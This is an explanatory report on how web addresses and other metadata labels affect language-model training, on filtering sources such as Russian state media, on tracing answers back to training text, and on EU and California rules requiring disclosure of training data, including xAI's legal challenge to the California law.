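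Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from grouping documents that belong together. The model doesn't need to recognise the name Wikipedia, since it can learn during training what documents with a certain string have in common. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more attention to useful groups, as Allen-Zhu and Li proposed, or may just organise what it learns better, without ranking the groups. Only the first would be a form of trust, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

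### Labels in the prompt

A model trained with labels also responds to them in its prompt. Gao and colleagues had their models write 4,096 short texts with an empty prompt, and the same number after the label "en.wikipedia.org". An automatic classifier rated the texts for toxicity, such as insults and obscenity. Given the Wikipedia label, the model trained with labels was several times less likely to write something toxic than an ordinary model given no label. The label also reduced toxicity in the ordinary model, but by less.

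This is a useful way to steer a model, but the result is mostly evidence about style. Wikipedia articles rarely contain insults, so a model that imitates them will rarely write any. That doesn't show that its writing is more accurate.

Labels can also affect answers to factual questions. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% without a label, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses can help too. The researchers made up a suitable domain for each benchmark, such as "factquizmaster.com", which raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2. The model had never seen a page from that site, so it must have responded to the words in the name. If models learn to prefer certain domains, someone might be able to benefit by registering one with a similar name, though nobody has tested this in training.

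In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues describe how to strengthen a label's effect. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, which it then converts into a probability. They calculate the scores once with the label and once without, and combine them:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

With γ = 1, this is the same as using the label alone. They chose γ = 1.5, which pushes the text further toward the label. They found topic and format labels particularly good for steering, since a person can pick "health" or "tutorial" without thinking of a suitable website.

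### Which labels speed up training

Fan and colleagues also tested whether other labels work as well as web addresses. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They labelled 90% of the text and mixed in the unlabelled text throughout training instead of saving it all for the end. For labels, they used the page's full address, its quality score, or its topic and format.

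Only the address helped, and only when the prompt began with five solved examples. In that setting, a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark average that an ordinary model reached after 100 billion. With no examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses finished at 46.9 and the ordinary model at 46.7, too close to count as a difference. Adding the quality score to the address removed the gain.

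They also tried the Princeton recipe and couldn't reproduce its benefit. With five examples in the prompt, it scored 46.7, the same as ordinary training. With no examples, it scored slightly lower than ordinary training. The two studies used different data and evaluation software, and either difference could be responsible. FineWeb-Edu is already a narrow selection of educational pages, so there may be less variation for a domain label to capture.

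A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025), reached a different conclusion about quality scores. It points out that the earlier scores were coarse. FineWeb-Edu's developers had rounded them to whole numbers and discarded everything below 3, so only three values remained. The follow-up used the unrounded score in steps of a tenth and had a language model write more specific descriptions of topic and format.

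| Label before each document | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, steps of a tenth | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Five trainable tokens with no information | 47.1 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |

With the finer quality scores, the model again needed about 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. Using the score and the address together helped the model learn faster at first but gave no advantage by the end of training.

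Fan and colleagues conclude that labels help when they are fine-grained. That fits the comparison within each type of label, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the finer quality score helped with a few dozen levels at most, while 576 combinations of topic and format did not. It also doesn't easily account for the five trainable tokens, which produced almost half of the gain from full addresses even though they were the same before every document and so carried no information about it. The differences are also small. The researchers averaged three runs for each kind of label that beat ordinary training, but the figure for ordinary training matches the single run in the earlier paper.

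A full address also often contains the page's title, which makes the text after it easier to predict. The address of the painter's thread might end in "how-to-tell-if-old-windows-have-lead-paint", and a model could learn a lot about the thread from that without learning anything about the forum.

Together, the studies make it likely that web addresses help small models learn somewhat faster, with almost no extra resources. They don't show whether the benefit holds for models trained on a hundred times as much text. Because they measure benchmark scores, they also can't show whether a model trained with web addresses would favor an encyclopedia over a forum when the two disagree.

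### Leaving out a source

A developer who doesn't want a model to learn from a source at all can remove its pages by web address. Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. They are unusually open about the reasons for the filter and its drawbacks.

Bergmanis and colleagues began by applying lists of blocked domains in every language. Some domains were listed for legal reasons. Since March 2022, the Council of the European Union has banned the broadcast and distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets in the EU, and the EU's General Court upheld this in July 2022 after RT France challenged it. Latvia's media regulator has restricted further sites within the same framework. Bergmanis and colleagues therefore describe the removal as "a legal obligation and not a research decision".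 The obligation is fairly clear for broadcasters and websites, but it is less obvious that a ban on distribution also covers training a model on archived pages.

When they looked at the Russian text that remained, they still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material. So they added a filter based on subject:

1. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds sets of words which tend to occur in the same documents.
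2. They looked for groups whose typical words concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people.
3. They deleted every document in those groups, about 5% of all the Russian documents.

No law required this step. The researchers justify it by arguing that Russian law has removed one side of these debates from the Russian web. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and a 2023 law extended the restrictions on what people may say about LGBT rights. They conclude that Russian pages on these subjects, on any site, show what the state permits. They didn't apply the subject filter to other languages, because writers in those languages can usually disagree in public.

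The filter is crude, as any filter by subject must be. It removes a state news report about the war, but also an exiled journalist's report on it and perhaps an essay on the Napoleonic Wars. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost some of the nuance of Russian society, including public discussion on forums. If the model is trained on little Russian text about the war, its answers in Russian will probably depend more on what it learned in other languages.

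Nobody knows whether the filter changed the model's answers, because training a second model without it would have cost too much and the researchers did no formal tests for political bias. They found no suitable tests for most of their languages and didn't want to translate American ones. They warn that the finished model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

Their experience shows why a list of domains isn't enough. Official wording had spread to sites that no regulator would think of blocking, much as Waight's group found in Chinese. Lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues searched for state media in FineWeb using 1,183 web addresses for 640 media companies, which a language model had proposed and they had checked by hand. Because these were current addresses, the search could miss older pages from outlets that had since moved. Publishers can also move on purpose to avoid a block.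 The Pravda network already had more than 190 websites when the French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024.

### Tracing an answer to training text

Someone who gets a surprising answer from a model may want to know which documents it came from. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, can search all of a model's training text for passages that match the answer word for word. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe using it on OLMo 2, whose training data contained 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It works as follows:

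1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears somewhere in the training text and can't be made longer without losing the match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. Estimate how unusual each stretch is by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. A low result means that the stretch is long, contains rare words, or both. Keep the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
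3. Collect up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole question and answer, and show them to the user.

Reading through the corpus would make the first step far too slow, so the developers prepare a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To look up a phrase, the program finds where it would fall in this order. If the whole phrase isn't there, the longest partial match is with one of the two neighbouring entries, so a single search is enough. For an average answer of 458 tokens, the main steps took about 4.5 seconds.

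In one of the researchers' examples, a model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace found these words in the training data and could show the page they came from and its web address. A user can then judge whether the page is reliable, or whether the words meant something else in context.

A match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that page. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. The tool shows only pages with the same words, but thousands of others may state the same fact differently. If the encyclopedia article states that "the town banned lead paint in 1971" and the painter writes "they outlawed the stuff in '71", a search for the first sentence will find only the article. It will then look like the only source, even if the model learned the year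 from both.

Small changes to a text can hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. In snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names split the text into short pieces that also appeared in many unrelated programs, and the true source no longer came first. On a measure that gives full marks for ranking the true source first and half marks for ranking it second, OLMoTrace fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a method designed for altered code. Rephrased web pages should cause similar trouble, because a rewriter changes far more than a few names. The tool could find the rewritten page in the corpus but not the original.

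Influence functions try to measure cause directly by using gradients to estimate how much each training document changed a particular answer, but Liu and colleagues consider them impractical for trillions of tokens. In 2024, Khalifa and colleagues described another approach, which adds a short training stage after pretraining. In this stage, each document has an identifier so that the model can learn to cite its sources. Developers can therefore use the method on a model they have already pretrained.

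OLMoTrace works for any model whose training data the operator can search. The Allen Institute offers it for its own OLMo models and has published the main part of the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run something similar on their own data, but outsiders can't.

### Audits and signed records

Outside researchers can audit public datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, traced the sources and licences of more than 1,800 finetuning datasets in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites often omitted the licence or listed the wrong one. In 2024, it checked the crawling rules of websites that supply several large web corpora. It found that within about a year, publishers had barred crawlers from roughly 5% of the text in C4 and more than a quarter of the text from C4's most important sources.

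Such audits record permissions and origins. They can show that a news site now blocks crawlers, but not whether a company trained on an older copy of the site. They don't assess whether the site's articles are true, and they cover only released datasets.

Content credentials are signed records that a publisher or a camera attaches to a file. They are based on an open standard that Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed. The record can include who made the file, what tool they used, and how somebody edited it later. Anyone can use the signature to check that nobody has altered the record since it was signed.

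Credentials could in principle prove that an article came from a certain newspaper, but not that it was accurate, and a state news agency could sign its articles as easily as any other publisher. Publishers mainly use credentials for images and video. Text loses them easily, because a person who copies a paragraph takes only the words, and so does an extractor that turns a web page into plain text. The standard is also voluntary, so a missing credential doesn't make a page suspect.

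### The European summary of training content

Disclosure laws require companies to describe their training data themselves. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Using a template the European Commission published in July 2025, they describe the main types of data, including licensed, crawled and synthetic text, and name large public datasets. For crawled text, most providers have to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected, while smaller companies have to list fewer.

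A reader could learn things from this list that other disclosures leave out, such as whether a large state news site was among a company's main sources. But the template doesn't require sampling weights, so the list might not show whether a model trained on Wikipedia once or seven times. A large network could also stay below the cutoff by dividing its articles among many small domains. And text that has spread to other websites counts towards those websites.

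A developer's summary also depends on other people's records. Tilde did no crawling itself. Bergmanis and colleagues describe their sources and filters partly to meet the AI Act's transparency rule. But they relied on the teams that had built the public datasets to handle publishers' requests that their text not be used in training. If one of those teams made a mistake, the mistake would carry over into the summary.

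The duty to publish a summary began in August 2025. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the Commission could enforce it from August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began. In late 2026, a provider may therefore still lawfully have no summary for an older model.

### California's disclosure law and xAI's challenge

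California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers who offer generative AI to people in the state have to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. Popular AI (2026), a newsletter, explains the rules in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law has 12 topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the kinds of data and the number of data points, which can be an estimate
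- whether the data include copyrighted or personal material
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law also applies to systems released since January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

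The summaries that companies have published so far are very broad. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into a few categories, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary is similar. Someone who wants to know how a model learned about lead paint will find out only that it trained on public web pages. Readers could learn more from the topics on cleaning and synthetic data, for instance that a company rewrites web pages before training, but only if the company goes into detail.

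xAI sued to block the law on December 29, 2025. According to *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, a report by Law360, the company called it a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap. It also argues that the law is too vague and that the state is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. California replies that the law calls only for general facts about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a single trade secret it would have to reveal.

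The level of detail is a problem for both sides. A summary as general as the published ones is unlikely to help a competitor much, but it is also unlikely to help the public find the source of a model's biases, which is one of the state's reasons for the law. At a hearing on November 18, 2026, one of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

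Several outside groups have sided with California. In July 2026, the Knight Institute at Columbia University filed a brief in *xAI v. Bonta*, arguing that AI companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work. *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (MLex, 2026) summarises another brief, in which researchers argue that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and benchmark questions that a model has already seen.

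A district judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than other speech, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The company appealed, and by November 28 the appeals court had not published a decision. The law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend it while the case continues, but according to an analysis in Lawfare, the court's reasoning is likely to affect other AI transparency laws. If the appeals court applies a stricter test than the district court did, states may find it hard to require anything more specific, such as a list of domains or the weight of each source.
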